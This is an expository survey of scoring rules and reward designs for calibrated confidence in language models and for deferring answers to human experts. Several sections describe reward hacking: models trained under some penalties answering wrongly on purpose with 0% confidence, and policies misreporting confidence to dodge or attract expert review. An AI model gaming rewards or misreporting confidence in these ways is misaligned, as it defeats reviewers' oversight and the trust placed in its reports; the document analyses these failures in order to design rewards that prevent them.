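Online labelling has a similar problem, since workers paid per answer will guess. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) designed a payment that makes it worthwhile to skip a question when the worker's chance of being right is below a threshold T. The requester mixes a few questions with known answers randomly among the rest and bases the payment only on those. Each right answer to one of these hidden questions multiplies the reward by 1/T, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. With T = 0.5 and three hidden questions, a reward that starts at 10 cents can reach 80 cents.

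Answering a hidden question multiplies the worker's expected reward by p/T, which is above 1 exactly when p is above T. She doesn't know which questions are hidden, so she should answer every question where p is above T and skip the others. Shah and Zhou prove that no other payment rule creates this incentive while also paying the minimum to a worker whose attempted answers to the hidden questions are all wrong. A worker who guesses on every two-option question expects 10 cents under this rule, compared with 40 cents under a scheme that adds up separate payments for each question, which can also be incentive compatible.

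The payment can also depend on the stated confidence level. For example, at low confidence, a right answer could multiply the reward by 4/3 and a wrong answer by 2/3. At high confidence, a right answer could multiply it by 3/2 and a wrong answer by zero. Skipping is then best when the chance of being right is below 0.5, low confidence is best between 0.5 and 0.8, and high confidence is best above 0.8.

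Shah and Zhou tested both versions against a fixed payment per right answer on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They ran nine tasks under three payment schemes, with 35 workers for each combination, for a total of 945 completed jobs. Attempted answers contained far fewer errors under the new payments, at similar or lower cost. When the researchers combined several workers' answers by majority vote, allowing skips lowered the error rate in most cases, often by half or more. But the new schemes also added an "I'm not sure" option, which the fixed-payment form lacked. Shah and Zhou would not expect moderate changes in the payment amounts to alter the results much after such brief exposure. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for letting people decline to answer than for the exact payment formula.

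### How far the precedent reaches

In certainty-based marking, an examiner marks every answer, and no student's mark depends on an answer being sent for correction. Shah and Zhou check only some answers, but choose them without regard to the worker's confidence. Both cases therefore support proper scoring where the confidence report affects only the score, but neither tests a rule that sends answers below a confidence threshold to expert review.

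If a tutor corrected every level 1 answer in the UCL scheme before it was marked, and the corrected answer were right 95% of the time, level 1 would earn 0.95 marks on average, whatever the student wrote. Level 2 would then be better only when 4p − 2 exceeds 0.95, where p is the student's chance of being right, or when p exceeds about 0.74. A student with a 0.7 chance of being right should therefore switch from level 2 to level 1. If the examiner instead gave full marks to every level 3 answer without checking it, level 3 would be the best choice even for a blind guess.

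## Rewarding right answers and accurate confidence together

When developers train language models to reason, they usually give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Once the model has written an answer, any confidence value it adds earns the same reward, so on average training doesn't push the model towards any particular value. Its confidence reports stay as they were before training or drift as other things about the model change.

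This reward also favours guessing. "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so an attempt with even a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward. Adam Kalai and colleagues made this argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). Hallucinations here are plausible but false statements. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* explains that the argument applies both to training and to the benchmarks developers use to compare models.

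### Correctness minus the Brier penalty

RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, is the method of *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Its reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty:

y − (r − y)².

A right answer stated with 0.9 confidence gets a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one gets −0.81. Because the Brier score is proper, the best confidence to report for any given answer is its true chance of being right, p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the policy also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

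The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To make some questions much harder than others, they removed one of the relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions, both from another third, and neither from the rest. They trained a second model on 15,000 mathematics problems. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers sampled 32 responses per question and reinforced the ones with higher rewards.

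The table compares RLCR with training for correctness alone. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers among answers with similar confidence.

| Trained on | Tested on | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
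| HotpotQA | six other tests | correctness | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | six other tests | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| mathematics | mathematics | correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| mathematics | mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| mathematics | five other tests | correctness | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| mathematics | five other tests | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR made confidence far more accurate on average, with little loss of right answers. It improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones less. With an AUROC of 0.69, a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen right one about 31% of the time, so a review threshold would let many errors through. Some of this overlap may be unavoidable, because the model may lack the information to tell those answers apart.

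Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers asked the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was only 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

The loss in accuracy can be larger. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics with each reward. On six sets of math problems, average accuracy under RLCR was 2.0 percentage points lower for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.6 points lower for Qwen3-8B, but 7.4 points lower for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (52.1% against 59.5%). The shape of the reward may be part of the reason. Raising an answer's chance of being right from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.10 to the expected reward under correctness alone but only 0.03 under RLCR, so RLCR rewards improvement less on questions the policy nearly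 always gets wrong.

To limit this loss, Lee and Lee have the model state a second number s, its confidence in its reasoning. They subtract a multiple of (r − s)² from RLCR's reward when the answer is right and a multiple of s² when it is wrong. The Llama model's accuracy recovered to 56.7%. On six tests outside mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error fell from 0.20 under RLCR to 0.16.

However, the two extra terms together make the reward improper. If both have weight 1, for example, the best report is r = p/(1 + p(1 − p)), which is about 0.69 when the true chance is 0.8. With a review threshold of 0.8, every answer with a true chance between 0.80 and 0.88 would go to the expert unnecessarily. The better calibration doesn't seem to depend on this distortion. When the penalty on wrong answers is the only extra term, p remains the best report, and the error was 0.15.

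### Wrong on purpose

The Brier score gives a perfect score to nonsense stated with 0% confidence, and training can lead a model to use this loophole. *Beyond Binary Rewards* took a model already trained for correctness and continued training it on the Brier score alone. The model's accuracy fell to zero, and it gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

Adding a reward for right answers prevents this only if that reward is large enough. Suppose the Brier penalty has weight k. An honest policy then expects

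p − k·p(1 − p) = (1 − k)p + kp².

The slope of this expression at p = 0 is 1 − k, so the expression rises everywhere only if k is at most 1. If k = 2, it equals p(2p − 1), which is negative for every p between 0 and one half. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so the policy does better by answering wrongly on purpose when it would get a question right less than half the time. For any k above 1, the same applies to every question with p below (k − 1)/k.

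The next table gives an honest policy's expected reward under several schemes. The scheme in the last column gives 1 for a right answer and subtracts the logarithmic penalty. A deliberately wrong answer would earn more wherever an entry is negative.

| True chance p | Correctness only | Brier, k = 1 | Brier, k = 2 | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
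| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

With the logarithmic score, honest effort earns less than a deliberate error for every p below about 0.65. A larger reward for right answers shrinks this range but can't remove it. If a right answer earns λ, the honest policy's expected reward changes with p at the rate λ + ln(p/(1 − p)). As p approaches 0, the logarithm falls without limit, so for any finite λ, a slightly better answer to a hard enough question lowers the expected reward. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it is bounded.

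*Beyond Binary Rewards* tested this with a small prediction game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It could also answer −1, which was never right, and report a confidence of 0. Under the logarithmic version, the model answered −1 almost every time and its accuracy was zero. Under RLCR, it was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02.

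On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version did not collapse in this way. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. But every question in that test came with both relevant paragraphs, so the test could have missed deliberate errors on harder questions.

### One test for a safe scheme

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* works out which schemes avoid the problem. Let f(r) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence r, and g(r) the reward for a wrong one. The paper calls a scheme non-hackable if it has three properties:

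- f rises with r and g falls with r.
- Reporting r = p has the highest expected reward.
- The expected reward of an honest policy rises with p.

The paper proves that a scheme with smooth f and g has these properties, allowing for ties, exactly when

f′(r)/(r − 1) = g′(r)/r ≤ 0 for every r, and f(0) ≥ g(0).

The equality follows from requiring the expected reward p·f(r) + (1 − p)·g(r) to have zero slope at r = p. The sign makes f rise and g fall. If the common value is strictly negative everywhere, p is the only best report.

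The last condition rules out deliberate errors. For a proper scheme, the honest policy's expected reward has slope f(p) − g(p), so a better answer raises the expected reward as long as a right answer earns more than a wrong one stated with the same confidence. Since f rises and g falls, the gap between them is smallest at a confidence of 0, and the condition only needs to be checked there. With a Brier penalty of weight k, f(0) = 1 − k and g(0) = 0, which gives k ≤ 1 again. The logarithmic version fails because f(r) falls without limit as r approaches 0.

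This adds one requirement to Savage's construction, in which any curve G that bends upwards gives a proper score and f(r) − g(r) is the slope of G at r. To reward right answers too, G must never slope downwards. RLCR's curve, p², meets this requirement because it rises from p = 0 to p = 1, but the curve for the Brier score alone, −p(1 − p), falls until p reaches one half.

### How far training followed the theory

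The same paper reports on models trained under more than a dozen schemes. The next table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on three of the paper's datasets, split by difficulty. In the modified HotpotQA, the researchers removed two sources at random from each question, which makes the question harder if either source was relevant.

| Dataset | Difficulty | Correctness only | Brier, k = 1 | Brier, k = 2 | Logarithmic |
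|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified HotpotQA | easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% |
| | medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 6.2% |
| | hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| BigMath | easy | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 93.9% |
| | medium | 75.5% | 74.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| | hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 27.5% |
| DeepMath-103K | easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | medium | 39.4% | 38.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
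| | hard | 41.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At k = 1, accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training throughout. At k = 2, the modified HotpotQA model lost a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. The DeepMath-103K model stopped giving right answers. By the end of training, models with this problem might answer "Unknown" with confidence 0. Results for two other small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B, were largely similar.

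The BigMath results are harder to explain. The model got only about a third of its hard questions right, so at k = 2 deliberate errors should have earned a higher reward on many of them, yet accuracy barely changed. The researchers leave open when the problem appears in practice.

Refusing every question may be easier to learn than refusing only some, which would fit the results on all three datasets. On DeepMath-103K, accuracy was near or below one half at every difficulty, so a policy could gain by answering everything wrongly. On BigMath, accuracy was well above one half for the easy and medium questions, so a policy had to recognise the hard ones to gain from deliberate errors. If this is right, a longer training run or a more capable model could reveal a fault that a short test on easy questions missed.

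The logarithmic score is usable at a low weight if the model can't report a confidence too close to 0. With a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, a model that could report a confidence of exactly 0 would still earn more by answering wrongly on purpose when its best answer had less than about a 1.3% chance of being right. But in these experiments, the lowest confidence a model could state counted as 1/202. At that confidence, a right answer earned 0 and a wrong one slightly less than 0, so the model never gained by answering wrongly on purpose. Accuracy stayed near that of correctness-only training on every dataset.

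Deliberate errors might be hard to notice in a review pipeline. An answer of "Unknown" with 0% confidence goes to the expert, who corrects it, so the final answers stay accurate while the expert's workload grows. Measuring the share of correct drafts before review would reveal the problem.

### Penalties of t/(1 − t)

Kalai and colleagues proposed a different remedy for guessing, which leads to the same family of schemes. The examiner announces a threshold t with each question. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The expected reward for answering is

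p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. At t = 0.8 the penalty is 4, the same odds as moving from level 2 to level 3 in the UCL exams.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* first trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct directly on this rule. It drew a threshold t at random for each question, stated the threshold and penalty in the prompt, and rewarded the model accordingly. The model learned to refuse more often, but its refusals hardly depended on t. Even at t = 0, where a wrong answer has no penalty, it declined some questions and often got fewer right than a model trained only for correctness.

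A fixed threshold also gives a model too little feedback to calibrate its confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a model that earned 0.5 for declining to answer still had a calibration error of 0.31 on HotpotQA, because its reward depended only on whether its confidence was above or below one half, as in a single one of Schervish's bets.

The better approach is to have the model state a confidence r and apply every threshold afterwards. For each t, the answer counts if r is at least t, and otherwise the model counts as having declined. The researchers rescaled the rewards so that they stay between −1 and 1: a right answer earns 1, declining earns 2t − 1, and a wrong answer earns −1. This leaves the break-even point at t. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

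- for a right answer, r + (r − r²) = 2r − r²
- for a wrong answer, −r + (r − r²) = −r².

Since 2r − r² = 1 − (1 − r)², this is exactly RLCR's reward.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* proves a general result about schemes that give each threshold t in Kalai and colleagues' original penalties any non-negative weight w(t). A right answer earns the total weight of the thresholds below r, and a wrong one loses the total of w(t)·t/(1 − t) over the same thresholds. Under mild technical conditions, every such scheme is non-hackable. Every smooth non-hackable scheme also has this form, apart from a constant added to each reward, as long as the constant for right answers is at least as large as the one for wrong answers.

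This also explains why deliberate errors don't improve the expected score. Giving a wrong answer with confidence 0 amounts to declining every bet, so it scores 0. Reporting confidence honestly amounts to accepting only the bets with thresholds below p. Each of those bets has a positive expected value, so the expected score can't be lower than 0.

Training on the averaged reward worked much better than announcing thresholds. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct got 39.5% right, compared with 36.1% after training for correctness alone. Its AUROC rose from 0.786 to 0.902, and its calibration error fell from 0.560 to 0.177. The improvement partly carried over to SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts on which the model was right only 5.8% of the time. Its AUROC there was 0.704, compared with 0.561 before training, but its calibration error was still 0.459.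 A review threshold set on mathematics would therefore let through far too many wrong answers on factual questions.

The researchers also had the model state a confidence for each step of its solution, which could direct an expert to the step most in need of checking. Only the final answer was graded, so they combined the step confidences into one number for scoring. Multiplying them tends to hide overconfidence. For example, ten steps at 0.8 give a product of 0.11, which is reasonable for a wrong solution even though the confidence in each step is fairly high. Using the lowest step confidence instead separated right steps from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.788 compared with 0.741 when GPT-5 judged the steps.

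### Which way to lean

A trainer has some choice over the weights w(t). Under RLCR, overstating confidence loses as much expected reward as understating it by the same amount. Other non-hackable schemes still make p the best report, but penalise errors in one direction more than the other. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* orders a series of these schemes from lenient to harsh on overconfidence.

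At the harsh end is a scheme that pays r for a right answer and r + ln(1 − r) for a wrong one. This is the formula that Karlsson and Lunander used in their exam at Örebro, without their added constant. It gives every threshold equal weight in the original t/(1 − t) scheme, while RLCR gives high thresholds less. For an answer with a true chance of 0.7, misreports lower the expected reward by these amounts:

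| Scheme | Reporting 0.6 | Reporting 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient on overconfidence ("Overconfidence-4") | 0.0056 | 0.0049 |
| RLCR | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Örebro formula | 0.0137 | 0.0216 |

The lean matters only because real training stops before the policy reaches the best report. In most experiments, models trained with the lenient schemes stated more confidence relative to their accuracy than models trained with the harsh ones. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath-103K, where many badly formatted answers distorted the results.

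A developer who cares more about missed errors than about experts' time might prefer the harsh end, but this can lower accuracy. On DeepMath-103K, Qwen2.5-3B got 33.1% of easy questions right with the Örebro formula, compared with 51.1% under RLCR. Deliberate errors don't increase the expected reward under either scheme, so the lower accuracy is a different problem. A likely cause is that the Örebro formula gives very little reward for honest effort on hard questions. An answer with a 0.3 chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05, compared with 0.09 under RLCR and 0.30 for correctness alone.

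### What changes when experts do the grading

In all these experiments, the trainer could grade every answer, whatever the model's confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* used only mathematics problems with numerical answers, because grading errors could make training unstable. A review pipeline, however, normally has grades only for answers whose confidence falls below the threshold.

Under RLCR, the missing grades can reverse the incentive. A policy gains by avoiding the grader when its only reward is a Brier penalty. RLCR's expected reward for an honest report is p², which is never negative, so avoiding the grader lowers the policy's reward if ungraded answers earn 0. Suppose an answer has a 0.85 chance of being right and the review threshold is 0.8. If the policy reports 0.85, the answer skips review and earns 0. If it reports 0.79, the answer goes to the expert and earns 0.72 on average,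 provided the reward is based on the draft. If the pipeline instead treated every unreviewed answer as right, the best report would be 1 for every answer.

RLCR is no better than the Brier score alone at stopping a policy from overstating its confidence to escape review. Reporting 0.7 as 0.8 lowers the expected reward by only 0.01, or by about 0.02 under the Örebro formula. A trainer can't just increase k, the weight of the Brier penalty, because above k = 1 the policy can earn more reward by answering wrongly on purpose. Increasing the reward for right answers in proportion removes that incentive, but it doesn't help when the policy gets credit for the expert's corrections, because that credit grows by the same factor.

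## Losses that build the hand-off to an expert into training

A developer can also add a penalty for sending an answer to review to the training loss, alongside the penalty for errors. This idea predates modern machine learning. In a study of character-reading machines, Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings.

### Chow's reject option

In the simplest version, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and declining to answer has a fixed loss c. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected loss of 1 − p, so Chow's rule is to decline when p is below 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) generalizes the rule to other kinds of loss by declining when the expected loss is at least c. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the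 loss for declining can vary from case to case, and the threshold varies with it.

Chow's rule is one of Schervish's bets, with a threshold of 1 − c and half the stakes. A wrong answer loses 1 − c more than declining would, and declining loses c more than a right answer would. As with any single bet, the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the chance of being right falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that at c = 0.2, chances of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, since both are above the threshold of 0.8, so a program can follow the rule without estimating either number. This is convenient for someone who only wants good decisions, but a drawback for someone who wants honest confidence, because nothing in this loss trains a model to tell 0.88 from 0.96.

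Chow's rule also needs the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, if a model overstates its confidence by 0.1 on history questions but reports it accurately on mathematics questions, thresholds of 0.9 for history and 0.8 for mathematics would make the same decisions as a threshold of 0.8 on the true probabilities.

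### When the expert can be wrong too

A fixed cost for declining ignores what happens to the question afterwards. In learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced in 2018, the question goes to an expert, and the expert's errors count as well. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write down a loss for the model and the expert together. Let h be 1 if the question goes to the expert and 0 if the model's answer stands. The system loss is

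(1 − h) · [model wrong] + h · [expert wrong],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. Write a for the expert's chance of being right on this question. The average loss is then 1 − p if the answer stands and 1 − a if the expert takes over, so the best rule defers when p is below a. The expert may know things the model doesn't, such as details that privacy rules keep out of the model's input. A question that looks hopeless to the model can therefore be easy for the expert.

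The system loss is hard to train on directly. It jumps between 0 and 1, so a small change to the model usually leaves it unchanged, and gradient training needs a slope to follow. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth stand-in, called a surrogate loss. They add "defer" to the list of possible answers and let the model spread its probability, q, over the longer list. The surrogate is

−log q(right option) − [expert right] · log q(defer).

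The first term moves probability towards the right option. The second moves probability towards deferral on every training case that the expert got right.

On average, this loss is a logarithmic score that weights each option by its true chance and deferral by a. The weights add up to 1 + a, so the loss is lowest when each probability equals its weight divided by 1 + a. Suppose three options have true chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the expert is right 95% of the time, so a is 0.95. The loss is then lowest with probabilities of 0.31, 0.15 and 0.05 for the options and 0.49 for deferral, so the question goes to the expert. If the expert were right only half the time, so a were 0.5, the first option would get 0.40 and deferral 0.33, and the model would answer. Since every weight is divided by the same number, deferral gets the highest probability exactly when a exceeds the true chance of the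 most likely option.

### What "consistent" guarantees

A surrogate loss is consistent if minimizing its average value also minimizes the system loss. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate is consistent, and it was the first consistent one for more than two answer options.

The guarantee covers only the decision to answer or defer. The probabilities are not honest confidence values, since the best option in the example has a true chance of 0.6 but a probability of 0.31. Dividing by the probability not assigned to deferral recovers the true chance (0.31/0.51 is about 0.6). A similar calculation estimates the expert's accuracy as q(defer)/(1 − q(defer)). Verma and Nalisnick showed in 2022 that this estimate has no upper limit. If a trained model assigns 0.6 to deferral, for example, the expert's estimated accuracy is 150%. They proposed a loss with a separate yes-or-no score for each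 option, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 1.

Consistency also assumes that training can reach any function, but a real model can represent only some functions. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, studied a simple case where one straight boundary decides the answer, another decides whether to defer, and some pair of boundaries makes no errors. All the earlier methods they tested failed to find a good pair. They also proved that no fast algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair with an error rate even slightly below one half, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

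Their new surrogate is −2 log(q(right option) + [expert right] · q(defer)). It treats answering correctly and deferring to a correct expert as equally good. Under mild conditions, minimizing it gives an error-free pair whenever the family contains one. They couldn't show whether it was also consistent in the original sense, but Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved that it is in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024).

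### More experts, worse answers

Dividing by 1 + a also narrows the gaps between options. In the example, the best option leads the second-best by 0.30 in true chance but by only 0.15 in the trained probabilities. With six such experts, the divisor is 6.7 and the lead shrinks to about 0.04, which makes the best option harder to learn from limited data.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *When More Experts Hurt* using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They added simulated experts one after another, each right 85% of the time on its own five dog breeds, 75% on other breeds, and no better than chance on everything else. In training, the classifier became less accurate as they added experts, and eventually so did the whole system, even though an ideal system can't get worse when it gains an expert.

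A charge for consulting the expert can cause similar trouble even with a single expert. One way to include a charge c is to add c to the weight of every option, so that deferral wins only if a − c exceeds the best option's chance. With 100 options and a charge of 0.15, this adds 15 to the total weight and shrinks the lead of 0.30 to less than 0.02.

PiCCE, the remedy of Liu and colleagues, rewards only the correct expert with the highest current score in each training case. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, object that this pushes down the scores of all the other correct experts, so a small early lead can become permanent and a rare specialist may drop out. They give up the shared list, and their model instead estimates the chance of each option separately from the chance that each expert is right, then compares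 them. In their comparison, it was the only method that stayed stable as the pool of experts grew, kept rare specialists in use, and beat a classifier working alone on all three real datasets.

Separate estimates are also closer to a review pipeline, where the model states p and the expert's accuracy has to come from another source. Mozannar and Sontag had argued that training should take the expert into account. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. A simple model trained alone on both groups fits neither, while one trained with the expert in view can specialize in the smaller group. This argument probably matters less for a large language model, which has the capacity to learn both.

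Most of these losses also need a fixed list of options, which a model that writes free text doesn't have. Two-stage deferral carries over most easily to such a model. It takes a finished model and trains only the rule that decides who answers. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) give consistent losses for this case, with a guarantee that training finds an error-free rule if the family of rules being searched contains one. When more than two candidates could answer, the guarantees need more assumptions.

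### The break-even threshold

Now suppose that the policy's own reward follows the system's costs. An unreviewed answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so it earns p on average. A reviewed answer earns the expert's accuracy minus a review charge, a − c. The stake in review is then

D = p − (a − c).

The policy earns more without review when p is above a − c. An honest report avoids review when p is at or above the review threshold t. These conditions agree for every possible p only if

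t = a − c.

With this break-even threshold, no other confidence report has a higher payoff than the truthful one. In the running example, the threshold is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80, the same as under Saketos and colleagues' cost rule.

| True chance p | Earned without review | Earned with review | Stake D | Route after an honest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.30 | expert |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.10 | expert |
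| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | +0.05 | stands |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | +0.15 | stands |

The stake is nonzero for most answers, which is fine as long as it changes sign at the threshold. If the threshold differs from this break-even point, a false report earns more than an honest one for answers whose confidence falls between the two.

The payoff is again one of Schervish's bets. Letting a wrong answer stand instead of reviewing it loses 0.8, and reviewing a right answer instead of letting it stand loses 0.2. Like any single bet, the payoff is proper but not strictly proper. Adding a Brier penalty of any positive weight makes the true chance the unique best report, provided the trainer can grade every draft.

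Review also brings back the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, because below the threshold the policy gets a reward of 0.8 whatever it wrote. With a Brier penalty of weight 1, an honest answer with a 0.7 chance of being right receives 0.80 − 0.21 = 0.59, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence receives the full 0.80. Adding the whole RLCR reward removes this incentive, because the honest answer then receives 0.80 + 0.49 = 1.29 and the deliberately wrong one still receives 0.80.

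### Handing over partway through an answer

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats the hand-off as an optimal stopping problem, in which a decision-maker receives evidence step by step and chooses when to stop. While a small model writes an answer, the system keeps a running estimate of its chance of success and can hand the work to a larger model at any step before the answer is finished. The system calculates this estimate from signals such as how widely the small model spreads its probability over the next word, not from a confidence the model states. It uses a formula fitted to earlier answers that were known to be right or wrong.

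At the last step, the choice and the threshold are the same as in a review pipeline. The threshold is the larger model's accuracy minus the penalty for handing over, where one wrong answer has a penalty of 1. In Shaikh's simulation, the accuracy is 0.90 and the hand-over penalty is 0.15, so the threshold is 0.75.

Setting the threshold is more complicated at earlier steps. A simple rule compares handing over now with finishing the answer, and adds the penalty for the remaining steps to the threshold. With 39 steps to go at 0.002 each, the threshold is 0.828. The small model starts with a 0.60 chance of success, so this rule handed over 62% of the questions after the first step. But one more step adds a penalty of only 0.002 and brings new evidence. The optimal rule accounts for this by working backwards from the last step, comparing the penalty for handing over with the expected penalty for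 going one step further. Its thresholds stay between 0.02 and 0.08 until the end and then jump to 0.75. In total, it handed over 40% of the questions, against 68% for the simple rule, and was right more often (96.0% against 93.4%).

Shaikh also shows that setting the threshold at the break-even point limits the harm from bad estimates. The average extra cost they cause is then at most the cost of a wrong answer times the average gap between the estimated and true chance of being right. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a review costs 0.25, which puts the break-even point at 0.75. If the threshold is 0.5, an answer with a true chance of 0.49 and an estimate of 0.51 stands, at an expected cost of 0.51. An accurate estimate would have sent it to the expert at a cost of 0.25, so an estimation error of 0.02 adds 0.26 to the expected cost. With the threshold at 0.75, an error of that size adds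 at most 0.02.

In a test on 257 programming tasks, Shaikh paired a Qwen2.5-Coder model of 1.5 billion parameters with one of 7 billion. Handing over to the larger model midway through an answer reached about 75% accuracy with 30% less computation than waiting for complete answers. The test was a single run with one pair of models, and it used a constant threshold instead of the optimal rule.

The test also exposed a weak point in the simulation, which assumed that the larger model was equally accurate on every question. In the test, the larger model was less accurate on the tasks where the smaller model needed help. It solved 80.9% of the tasks overall, but only 54 (56%) of the 97 that the smaller model failed. It must therefore have solved about 96% of the tasks that the smaller model could do by itself.

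### The value of review

When the expert's accuracy varies, low confidence alone is the wrong basis for choosing which answers to review. Suppose one answer has a 0.60 chance of being right and the expert has a 0.62 chance of answering that question correctly. For a second answer, the chances are 0.75 and 0.98. If the expert has time for only one review, choosing by low confidence sends the first answer, which raises its chance of being right by 0.02. Reviewing the second would raise its chance by 0.23.

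The value of review is this improvement, a − p, with a and p both specific to the question. Review is worthwhile when its value exceeds the charge c. Kiyani and colleagues use a more general value of support, which reduces to this definition when all that counts is whether the final answer is right. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues also consider a cap on the share of questions that may go to the expert. Under such a cap, the best plan is to send the questions with the highest value of review until the cap is reached, and the value of the last question sent then serves as the charge.

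Variation in the expert's accuracy also affects honesty, because each question then has its own break-even threshold. With a charge of 0.15, the thresholds for the two questions are 0.47 and 0.83. Suppose the pipeline uses 0.80 for both. On the first question, the policy earns 0.60 if its answer stands and 0.47 if the expert reviews it. Reporting 0.80 instead of 0.60 therefore gains 0.13 and adds only 0.04 to a Brier penalty of weight 1. A threshold that is right on average doesn't keep reports honest if the policy can tell which questions the expert finds difficult.

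The value of a hand-off can also depend on what the expert sees. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, train a system to choose both an expert and a source of extra information, such as retrieved passages for checking a claim. A source may help one expert correct a mistake but add little for another, so extra information sometimes changes which expert is best.

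### One objective, and a label for every case

Deferral losses assume that the answers and the hand-off serve the same objective, so the developer minimises a single loss that covers both. In a pipeline that trains a policy by reward, the developer chooses the reward separately, and it may not match the system loss. If the policy receives full credit for the expert's answer and no charge for review is deducted, its break-even point is 0.95, and an answer with a 0.85 chance of being right receives 0.10 more expected reward with review. If reviewed answers receive no reward, the break-even point is 0 and review never increases the policy's reward. The review threshold is 0.8 in both cases. Consistency doesn't help here because it describes the result of minimising the system loss, and this policy maximises something else.

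Joint training can also tolerate poor answers from the model where the expert is strong. Mozannar and Sontag describe a variant of their loss that gives less weight to the cases the expert gets right, so that training focuses on the rest. This is sensible if the loss includes a penalty for using the expert's time. Otherwise, the model can leave more and more of the work to the expert without being penalized.

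These losses also assume that each training case has a question, the right answer and the expert's answer. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues note that collecting both kinds of answer is expensive. The right answer and the expert's answer should come from different people. In their example of chest X-rays, the right answer could be the consensus of three or more radiologists, while the expert is one radiologist who took no part in that consensus.

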